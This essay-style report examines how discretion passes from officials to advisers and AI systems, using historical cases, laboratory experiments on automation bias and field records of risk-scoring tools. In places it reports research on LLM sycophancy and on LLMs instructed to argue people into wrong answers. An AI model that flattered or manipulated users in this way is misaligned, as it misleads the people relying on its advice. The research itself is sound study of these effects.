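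Perak's original treaty terms were hard to restore. In 1924 its sultan travelled to London to ask the government to follow the treaty "in its exact terms". He said that even minor public works by then needed permission from the federal capital, and that his State Council had almost nothing to do.

### Egypt, where the ministers disagreed

Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 to put down a rebellion and stayed. In theory the Khedive, Egypt's hereditary ruler, governed with Egyptian ministers under the distant authority of the Turkish sultan. Britain's representative had only the title "Agent and Consul-General". Britain sent Lord Dufferin to reorganise the government, and according to *Europe and Africa*, he placed European advisers in every branch of it and left the public posts to Egyptians. *Europe and Africa* calls the advisers' position "extra-legal", meaning that they had no place in Egypt's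 formal constitution.

Egypt, unlike Perak, had ministers with firm views, and they refused when Britain wanted Egypt to abandon the Sudan. The Spectator reported in February 1884 that the British government had insisted on a new ministry that would consent. A British despatch that January had already stated the general rule that ministers who did not follow British policy on important questions would have to leave office. A member of parliament recited the rule in 1903, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, and the government replied that nothing had changed in nineteen years. Another minister had put it more gently, according to Hansard, telling the Commons that Britain did not intend to take over Egypt's administration but claimed the right to advise, and said "that that advice shall be attended to".

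The Special Mission to Egypt (1921), a British inquiry under Lord Milner, attributed the agent's power to the army of occupation and to the duties he gradually took on. These made him "the real arbiter of the country", though he was always careful to respect the theory that Egypt governed itself. The quarrel over the Sudan had little to do with knowledge, since the ministers who lost their jobs understood the question and reached a different answer.

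### Mayors of the palace

The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, in what is now France, Belgium and Germany, until 751. An official called the mayor of the palace ran their household. Einhard, a courtier of Charlemagne, wrote that the last of these kings, Childeric III, sat on the throne with long hair and a flowing beard and gave ambassadors the answers he had been "instructed or commanded to give". The king owned one estate and otherwise lived on an income that the mayor could withdraw. In 751 the mayor, Pippin, deposed him and became king himself.

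The mayor of the palace's hold on the king rested on property and soldiers, so a king reciting someone else's answer is only a little like a minister reading out a drafted one. The foreword to Einhard's *The life of Charlemagne* explains that Pippin's father, Charles Martel, seized church lands and used them to support heavily armed cavalry who served him. When the king died in 737, Charles governed without one. His sons put another Merovingian on the throne in 743, which suggests that the empty title was still useful to them.

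Einhard is a poor witness because he wrote at the court of Charlemagne, Pippin's son, whose family had taken the throne. Brittain (2025) points out how abruptly the accounts turn the violent, active Merovingians into feeble ones. Palmer (2025), in *'Do-Nothing Kings'*, connects the label with the kings' attention to bureaucracy over warfare. Fouracre, in *Comparing the resources of the Merovingian and Carolingian states*, doubts that anyone can easily show that the new dynasty was richer than the old. *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals* (2010) accepts that Pippin became king but questions the official story of how he did so, including whether the pope took part in 751. The mayors did rise to power, but the picture of kings too idle to notice is probably propaganda by the mayors' descendants, and people who worry about ministers becoming figureheads should be careful about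 relying on it.

### The timetables of July 1914

Germany's general staff prepared war plans, and Kaiser Wilhelm II had the right to order the army to war. By 1914 the staff had one plan for a major war, which was to send most of the army west through Belgium to defeat France quickly before turning on Russia. In 1913 the staff had stopped updating a separate plan for deploying mainly in the east.

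On 1 August a telegram from the German ambassador in London seemed to suggest that Britain might keep France out of the war. Kaiser Wilhelm told the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east instead. Moltke replied that this was impossible, because the deployment of a million men had taken a year to plan and improvising another would produce a disorderly crowd without supplies. The Kaiser still ordered a division not to enter Luxembourg. Later that night another message from London showed that the offer had been a misunderstanding, and he let Moltke go ahead.

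Moltke made no threats, but he had the information, Wilhelm had only a few hours, and only one option had been kept ready. This is close to the take-it-or-leave-it budget in the agenda-setting model. Moltke may also have been wrong, and Wilhelm had no railway specialist in the room to challenge him. One such specialist, General von Staab, was so offended by the slight to his profession that he published a book in 1925 to show how the trains could have carried much of the army east.

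In Russia, the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, first wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, as a warning. The generals objected that a partial mobilisation would wreck a general mobilisation if Germany entered the war. Tsar Nicholas approved general mobilisation on 29 July, withdrew it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, and approved it again the next day.

Historians disagree about how much the mobilisation plans of 1914 determined the decision to go to war. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that statesmen meant to deter one another, but their railway schedules committed them to fight. Marc Trachtenberg replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that the political leaders had not lost control. He argued that they knew general mobilisation would mean war, and that Russia's leaders chose it because they had come to think war was unavoidable.

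Trachtenberg's argument is more convincing for Russia, where the Tsar cancelled the mobilisation order once and restored it only after his foreign minister as well as his generals persuaded him. Taylor's is stronger for Germany, where the plan required an attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège within days of mobilisation. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have learned of this only at the end of July. Even so, the plan explains why a war in the east had to begin in the west, but not why Germany's leaders had been willing to risk a war over Serbia.

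### A score for the risk of attack

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security service, built a computer model to warn when the Soviet Union became weak enough to tempt the United States into a surprise nuclear attack. Most of what is public about the model comes from a secret 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the government released in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors to calculate Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Its makers regarded 60 percent as safe and 40 percent as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45 percent.

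From 1981 the KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming attack, in an operation called RYaN. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Officers were to count lit windows at the Ministry of Defence and watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors aren't paid. Gordievsky said that his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports made Moscow more alarmed.

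It is much less clear whether the score influenced Soviet leaders. The board thought that Soviet fears in 1983 were genuine and that NATO's Able Archer exercise that November had been more dangerous than American analysts realised at the time. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues from Eastern-bloc sources that the Soviet leadership did not expect an attack during the exercise. Historians have not traced a particular Soviet decision to the model. It may have frightened the Politburo, or it may have put a number on fears that its members already had from remembering the German invasion of 1941. The case is better evidence that an institution can give a system inputs that produce the answer it expects than that a computer can take control.

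### Two offices that Congress could ignore

The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, partly to stop depending on the president's staff for figures. The CBO estimates what bills would cost but makes no policy recommendations, and Congress can pass a bill whatever the estimate.

Legislators nevertheless write bills with the estimate in mind. In 2009 Senate Democrats adjusted their health bill until the CBO's estimate of its cost fell below President Obama's ceiling of about $900 billion over ten years. In 2017 the CBO projected that a Republican bill to replace the resulting law would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026, and that figure dominated the debate. The House passed an amended version before the CBO had finished estimating its effects, and the Senate never passed a replacement.

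Congress itself gave these estimates some of their weight. Its budget rules make certain bills harder to pass if they add to the deficit, so a change in an estimate can change how many votes a bill needs. But Congress can also change how a bill's effect on the deficit is measured. In 2025 the CBO estimated that the Senate's tax and spending bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans chose to measure it against a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue. By that measure the bill appeared to save about $0.5 trillion, and they passed it. Both the usual estimate and the decision to set it aside were public, unlike the scoring template in the flood-fund example.

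The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had less protection. Congress set it up in 1972 to explain scientific and technical questions, under a board of six senators and six representatives split equally between the two parties. It wrote about 750 reports, which usually set out options without choosing between them. When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 and wanted to show they could cut Congress's own spending, they ended the office's funding of roughly $22 million a year. Critics had complained that its reports came too late to be useful and that members could consult scientists directly.

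The Office of Technology Assessment's expertise gave it no power over Congress, which stopped funding it in 1995. Congress could pass bills without the office's reports, whereas the law requires the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the cost of most bills that committees approve. This difference suggests that expert advice lasts when a procedure requires it. That is a reason to watch for rules that make an AI system's output a compulsory step, even if nobody has to agree with the output.

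### What carries over to AI

Egypt and the mayors are poor analogies for an AI adviser, which has no army, police or land. In both cases, people with force found it convenient to leave the title with someone else. But an institution can put force behind an AI's advice. If a ministry punishes caseworkers for departing from a system's recommendations, the caseworkers are in much the same position as the Egyptian ministers, though the pressure comes from their employer.

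Germany in 1914 is a closer parallel, because Moltke's influence over the Kaiser that evening came from what he knew. It also depended on there being little time and no alternative plan ready. A second plan would have been worth having in Berlin even if nobody ever used it. Congress had months to consider a bill, and it had competing figures from the White House and outside economists. Someone using an AI system to advise on a decision that must be made within hours may be in a position more like the Kaiser's. Operators of air-defence systems have had only minutes or seconds.

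Perak and Kedah suggest that an institution keeps such alternatives by keeping staff who can do the work themselves. A department that still employs people who can rank applications can reject the software's list and make its own, but one that has let them go is closer to Perak, where the work could hardly continue without the Resident. Managers can create this dependence by spending less on staff each year, even if the software has no such aim. The first sign may be that nobody can say how long the work would take without the system. The OTA shows that ending an adviser's contract is easy when the institution can carry on without the adviser.

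An AI adviser could advise more institutions at once than any of these predecessors. Each Resident worked in one state, but they all answered to the same governor. Gibson argued that this made the federation of 1895 possible, because it is hard to see what authority could have made four sovereign states uniform if the sultans had still been running their own administrations. Credit rating agencies and proxy advisers, which recommend how shareholders should vote, already reach many clients at once with no power to compel them. A company that supplies one AI model to twenty ministries could change the advice they all receive with a single update, though each minister would keep the right to refuse that advice.

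## Do people check AI advice before they follow it?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a busy office-holder approves proposals without checking them because checking would take more effort than it is worth. Experiments can test whether people behave this way, and whether they check more when an adviser is unreliable. The results vary widely. In one set of experiments people followed wrong AI answers about four times in five, while in another they rejected an algorithm's advice about nine times in ten.

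Research on the question began in aviation. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in 1996. In a 1999 laboratory study with Mark Burdick, they found that people doing a simulated flight task performed worse with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than with no aid. People with the aid missed events it didn't flag (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it (errors of commission). Most of the recent experiments test only errors of commission, by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they take it.

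### When the contrary evidence is in plain view

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. A random half were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest were told that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc would have counted following the score more often when it came from the algorithm as automation bias.

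None of the three experiments showed that people follow an algorithm's advice more often than consultants' advice. In the first, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when an algorithm had produced the score, and 11.9% did when consultants had. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8% for the algorithm and 9.5% for the consultants, a gap small enough to be chance. In the third, 1,345 Dutch civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultants (4.8% compared with 8.6%), and that gap is unlikely to be chance.

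The Dutch government had resigned a few weeks before the third experiment, over a scandal in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk when choosing which childcare benefit claims to check. Among the 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was 6.9% to 8.8%, which could be chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the civil servants were reacting to the scandal and had no lasting distrust of algorithms.

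Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the second and third experiments, some participants saw the lowest score next to a Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. In the second, 12.3% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the surname was Moroccan, and 8.6% when it was Dutch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as selective adherence, but the evidence is thin. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which tests only for an effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.04, against 0.083 on a two-sided test). Most of the gap also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the rates were 11.6% and 10.6%, though this contrast between the two sources may also be due to chance.

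The civil servants did the reverse, dismissing the Moroccan-Dutch teacher 5.0% of the time and the Dutch one 8.3%. The scandal may have made them more careful, or they may not have wanted to look prejudiced in a survey run by a panel with links to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also review American experiments by Green and Chen, in which members of the public relied more on a risk score when it rated a black defendant high risk or a white defendant low risk. So selective adherence probably happens, but we can't tell from the Dutch results how common it is among officials.

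These experiments are not enough to show that people check advice well. The contrary evidence was next to the score in plain language, so participants didn't have to look for it. There was also no correct answer. If the scores really were 95% accurate, people who rejected them nine times in ten may have relied on them too little.

### When checking takes work

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Across three experiments, 1,372 people attempted seven puzzles each, giving 9,593 answers. Most could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong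 one to others, each with a short explanation.

Shaw and Nave tested 359 people in a laboratory in the main part of their first experiment. Participants who opened the AI chat followed its answers 92.7% of the time when they were right and 79.8% of the time when they were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender".

Reports of the research differ on how often people followed wrong answers, with some giving about 80% and others about 73%. Shaw gave the higher figure in an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), and said it came from the first experiment. In the second, people followed wrong answers 74.6% of the time with no time limit and 72.3% of the time when they had 30 seconds. Roughly pooling all three experiments also gives about 73%, so the lower figure probably comes from either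 the second experiment or the pooled results.

Both figures leave out the puzzles on which people never opened the chat. In the first experiment, people opened it on 53% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, so they followed the wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles. Some of those people would have made the same mistake without help. People with no chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had one got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% when they were wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, while right advice raised it by about 25. People did slightly better on average with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none. They also became overconfident, rating their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone.

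In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right answers a little more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong answers. They got 45.5% right on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on puzzles with no chatbot.

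### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't show which one helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied only the feedback. Participants answered 30 questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of them with an LLM told to argue for a particular answer. The LLM was right in all of the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues recorded how often it persuaded participants.

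When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the LLM that had always been right persuaded 95% of them on the last question and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. Without feedback, they persuaded 90% and 89%. Participants had been unsure about these questions, so some would have switched anyway.

In another experiment, a harder test with 420 students, the last question was the one each student had already answered correctly with the most confidence, and the LLM argued for a wrong answer. With feedback, an LLM with a perfect record talked 67% of students out of the correct answer, while one that had always been wrong did so with 21%. Without feedback, the previously accurate LLM persuaded 38% and the inaccurate one 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM's ability to argue also mattered, as conversations persuaded 42% of students across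 all the conditions, while a one-line message stating the answer persuaded only 17%.

Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in the LLM was high from the first conversation and fell when they learned of errors. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and to trust the LLM more as it proved accurate. In a comparison with human advisers, the LLM persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, while the humans persuaded 50%.

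An LLM instructed to persuade people of false answers is an extreme case, and a real advisory system won't be wrong every time. But many officials would recognise the position of the students who got no feedback. Those students could judge each argument on its merits but never found out whether the previous one had been right.

### Doctors and citations

People who know the subject should be better at catching errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw an answer from an LLM called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. The share of correct answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors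 corrected 110 errors and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones.

Doctors were more likely to abandon a right answer after wrong advice from CORA when a cited passage seemed to support that advice. In decisions where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when no passage seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random. Doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their answer.

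The doctors had good reason to take citations seriously. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated them saw a supporting passage, and on 66% of the others. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a citation seems to turn soft information into hard information. This works only if the reader can judge whether the passage settles the question, and these doctors were specialists reading about their own field.

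Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates. Their performance improved overall, but wrong advice overturned correct first judgements at a rate of about 7%, within the range of 6 to 11% found in earlier clinical studies. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the system.

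Rates like these are easy to misread because they depend on which decisions researchers count. In the dermatology study, doctors were initially right and CORA was wrong in 48 of 736 decisions, and doctors gave up their correct answer in 17 of those 48. That is 35% of the decisions where they could have made this mistake, but only about 2% of all decisions. The 35% is the better measure of how well doctors resist bad advice. A hospital deciding whether to buy CORA should compare the 2% with the much larger share of decisions that CORA improved.

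### Does flattery make things worse?

LLMs tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, the LLM succeeded more often when it flattered people, although it may also have flattered people who were already starting to accept its answer. Sycophancy could also make an office-holder surer of her own first thought, if she asks for advice and the LLM repeats that thought in better prose.

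In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, which included dividing money between investments, forecasting the stock market and choosing how much to give to someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an LLM before deciding. The LLM gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it.

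Even so, the conversations on average moved people away from their initial leanings. The choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, a modest effect. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the LLM would instead drive choices further apart. An LLM instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it didn't drive them further apart than having no conversation.

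Conlon and Schwardmann attribute their result to the LLM's information outweighing its flattery. Talking to the ordinary version made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, which supports this explanation. But the experiment measured whether people's choices became more extreme, not whether they checked what they read, and people can accept a moderating argument as uncritically as a flattering one.

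### Ignoring good advice

Some people reject advice that would have helped them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

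By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than members of the public did, which made them less accurate.

People underuse human advice too. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, although moving halfway is generally sensible when the advice is honest and independent. People can also remain reluctant to use advice when they are well informed about the adviser. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc review an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. An algorithm's predictions did not significantly change theirs, even when they learned how accurate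 it was or had an incentive to be right.

The dermatologists erred more often by relying too little on CORA than by relying too much. In 171 decisions, CORA was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong, and the doctor kept the wrong answer in 61 of them. By comparison, doctors gave up 17 correct answers when CORA was wrong.

Over-reliance and aversion may both arise because people judge an adviser by the errors they happen to see. If nobody notices the errors an LLM makes when it summarises files for a ministry, people may trust it more than they should. A forecasting model that publishes a number every month will be visibly wrong quite often, so people may trust it less than it deserves.

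### A thousand cases

Suppose an agency has to decide 1,000 claims, each with a correct answer of yes or no. A caseworker alone would get 300 wrong, and the system would get 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the caseworker would be wrong on 30% of claims whether or not the system was right. Both would then be wrong on 30 claims, only the system on 70, and only the caseworker on 270.

If she accepts every recommendation, the agency makes 100 errors. She can improve on this only if she rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones. Suppose she does as well as the doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues, who adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. She then catches 45 of the system's errors but also rejects 96 of its correct recommendations, for a total of 100 − 45 + 96 = 151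 errors. That is about half what she would make alone, but about 50% more than if she had accepted every recommendation. Her override rate would be 14%, which a manager might well take as a sign of careful supervision.

Deference is sensible here unless she can tell when the system is likely to be wrong. Suppose it marks 100 cases as uncertain, and these include 50 of its 100 errors. It is right about 50 of the marked cases, and she would be right about 70 if they were no harder for her than the rest. If she decides those 100 herself and accepts the other 900 recommendations, she makes 30 errors and the system makes 50. The total of 80 is fewer than either would make alone. Information that the system doesn't have, such as a phone call from the claimant, can also help her tell when it is likely to be wrong.

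These totals count all errors equally. If the 45 errors she catches would have left families without money for food, and the 96 she adds are small overpayments, her review is worth having even though it raises the total number of errors. The example also assumes that her errors are unrelated to the system's. If the system learned from past decisions by people like her, it may share their mistakes, and she will catch fewer of them.

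The case for deferring also depends on the system staying accurate. If the kinds of claim change and the system starts to get 400 wrong, a caseworker who accepts all its advice will make 100 more errors than she would have made alone. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that she may not notice without feedback.

### From experiments to institutions

Shaw told Dolan that the puzzle experiments are a clean demonstration of the phenomenon "rather than a complete map of AI use ...". The participants had little at stake, while an official deciding a real claim has training and can consult colleagues and a file. The third puzzle experiment suggests that rewarding accuracy could also help. But an institution may reward speed, or require officials to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation.

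Governments also get less feedback on their decisions than participants in laboratory experiments do. A flood defence may not face a serious test for ten years, and nobody sees how the rejected projects would have performed. So many policy decisions are closer to Jones and colleagues' experiments without feedback, in which an LLM's bad record made no difference to how much people trusted it on the last question.

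Officials may resist AI advice less than the doctors and pathologists in these experiments did, because the clinicians had all recorded their own judgements before they saw the advice. An official who opens a file with a recommendation at the top may never form a judgement of her own to compare it with. Institutions also often have several people approve a decision. They may catch one another's errors, or each may assume that someone else has checked. These experiments tested people one at a time, so they don't show which is more likely.

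Most of the experiments also lasted a single session, so they can't show how reliance changes over years of use. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that their participants were sceptical partly because they had little experience of such systems, whereas pilots use reliable automation every day and come to trust it. If so, officials may defer more as AI systems improve and become routine. This deference could still reduce total errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch.

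Finally, the recent experiments gave people a question and asked them to choose or estimate an answer, so they provide very little evidence about agenda control. Nobody had to notice that a poor district had sent no application, or ask what was in the 200 files the software had discarded. The civil servants in the third Dutch experiment were the only real officials in any of these studies, and they made decisions about imaginary teachers. Records from courts and agencies that use risk scores are more direct evidence because they show what officials did in real cases.

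## How does discretion pass from officials to systems?

Agency records, like the experiments, show officials following software in some cases and rejecting its advice in others. Job centres in Poland and police in Spain have hardly ever changed the result their software proposed, while judges in Kentucky rejected the recommended outcome about two-thirds of the time. In all three places, the software turned a fixed list of facts into a score or category, and an official had the right to disagree with it.

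### Officials who kept the score

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that qualified for different kinds of help. The software scored answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and gender, came from the person's registration, and a clerk picked the other sixteen from set options during an interview. *Poland*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reports that about two thirds of people were placed in the second group, which got most of the resources, and about 30% in the third, which in practice got little. Clerks could change the result, but they did so in just under 1% of cases in early statistics and under 4% in later ones. According to the report, most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

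Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how much danger a woman who has reported domestic violence faces from her partner. In 2022 an officer in Madrid answered its 35 yes-or-no questions about Lobna Hemid, and the software rated her risk as low. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), the police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later.

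Officers go along with VioGén 95% of the time, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had offered the Spanish government a free internal audit, but it never took place. Eticas then audited the system from outside, with a foundation that works with survivors of domestic violence (Eticas, 2024). VioGén may still do more good than harm. The Star reports that it has reduced the overall number of repeat attacks. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* calls its performance reasonable, but adds that some officers rely on it blindly and that it may have systematically underestimated risk.

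Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, and officials consult its ratings when deciding on parole, temporary leave and transfers. Psychologists, social workers and other staff enter their findings about each prisoner every six months, and about 100 "validators" decide whether the resulting rating is right. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, estimated in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators agree with the algorithm in at least 95% of cases. An audit found the exact calculations opaque, and Euronews (2024) reports that the auditors' interviews found confusion among frontline staff about how the prisons arrive at a final rating. Staff who don't understand how a rating is produced are less able to notice when it is wrong.

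### Judges and call screeners who disagreed

Kentucky's courts have had some kind of risk score for defendants awaiting trial since the 1970s. In 2011 the state required judges to consider the score, and made release without bail money the default for anyone whose score was low or moderate. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and fell below its old level within a couple of years. The median judge followed the default for only 37% of eligible defendants. Some judges followed it for more than 70%, and others for almost none.

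Judges who keep their discretion don't necessarily use it well. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a statewide score to identify the 25% of non-violent offenders least likely to reoffend, so that judges could keep them out of prison or jail. The median judge did so for only about 40% of those the score recommended, but the score still affected sentences. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just low enough for the recommendation with otherwise similar offenders who narrowly missed it. Those with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23%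 shorter.

The Virginia judges disagreed with the score mostly about young people. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual rise was 4 points. The score measured only the risk of another crime, while the judges also cared about how much blame a teenager deserves. Reoffending did not clearly fall after judges began using the score, and they seemed to use it less over time. In the version published five years later, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) still describe the departures as systematic and as a sign that judges had other objectives.

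The best field evidence that staff can catch a system's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the child will later be removed from home. For a time, a technical fault fed the model some wrong inputs, so some displayed scores were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the screeners' decisions with recalculated scores. The screeners had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they followed it less often when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

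The screeners had the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they could notice a score that didn't fit. An error built into the model, such as a tendency to overrate the risk in poor families, might be harder to spot. Some evidence suggests that they resisted errors of that kind too. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that the county's investigation rates for reports about black and white children would have differed by 20% if the tool had decided alone, but differed by 9% with the screeners deciding.

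### What a low override rate can hide

If police officers assess 1,000 cases and keep the software's rating in 950, they override it 5% of the time. If they would have chosen the same rating in 900 cases without the software, they disagreed with it in 100 and gave way in 50 of those. If they would have chosen the same rating in only 600, they disagreed in 400 and gave way in 350, handing over far more of the decision. The 95% figures for VioGén and RisCanvi come without any record of what officials would have decided unaided, so they don't show how often officials gave way.

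Officials can also use their discretion before the software produces a result. Some Polish clerks chose interview answers that would put a person in the group they thought right, so the records showed them agreeing with the computer. AlgorithmWatch found that practice varied with each office's culture, which the national override rate doesn't show because it combines all the offices. In many areas the computer decided, while in others its result was one part of a wider diagnosis. Some clerks also adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations.

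How much officials should agree depends on how good the advice is, and the figures for RisCanvi are easy to misread. In data from an official report of 2014, the system had given a medium or high rating to 77% of the prisoners who reoffended, and a low rating to 57% of those who didn't. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the prisoners with medium or high ratings did not reoffend. These figures fit together if about 11% of all prisoners reoffended. Of 1,000 prisoners, 110 would then reoffend, and RisCanvi would flag 85 of them along with 383 of the other 890. (Eticas writes that 42.7% of flagged prisoners did not reoffend, but this is probably the share of non-reoffenders whom the system flagged.)

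A validator who accepts all 468 flags may not be trusting the software blindly, even though 383 of them are false alarms. About 18% of the flagged prisoners reoffend, compared with 5% of the rest, so a careful person without the software might be wary of many of the same people. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, finds it about as accurate as human experts and somewhat more lenient. If he is right, validators who overrode it more often might keep more people in prison without making anyone safer.

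The override rate is less useful than knowing whether officials reject wrong results more often than right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues could test this in Allegheny because they could later identify the errors the fault had caused. Agencies rarely have a list of known errors, so they tend to report the override rate instead.

Clerks in Poland and call screeners in Pennsylvania may not differ much in how carefully they think. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, attributes clerks' oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, as well as to the mental limits that experiments usually measure. If working conditions matter this much, an institution can move discretion away from its staff without deciding to.

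### The price of disagreeing

Clerks at Polish job centres had to justify changing the software's result but not accepting it. A rule like this makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing, whether or not the result is right. Kentucky also asked judges to give a reason when they departed from the default, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough, and judges departed from it constantly. So a duty to give reasons doesn't by itself make officials defer. Its effect probably depends on how busy they are and who reads the reasons. Every Polish job centre had the same rule, so their record can't show how much of the clerks' agreement it caused.

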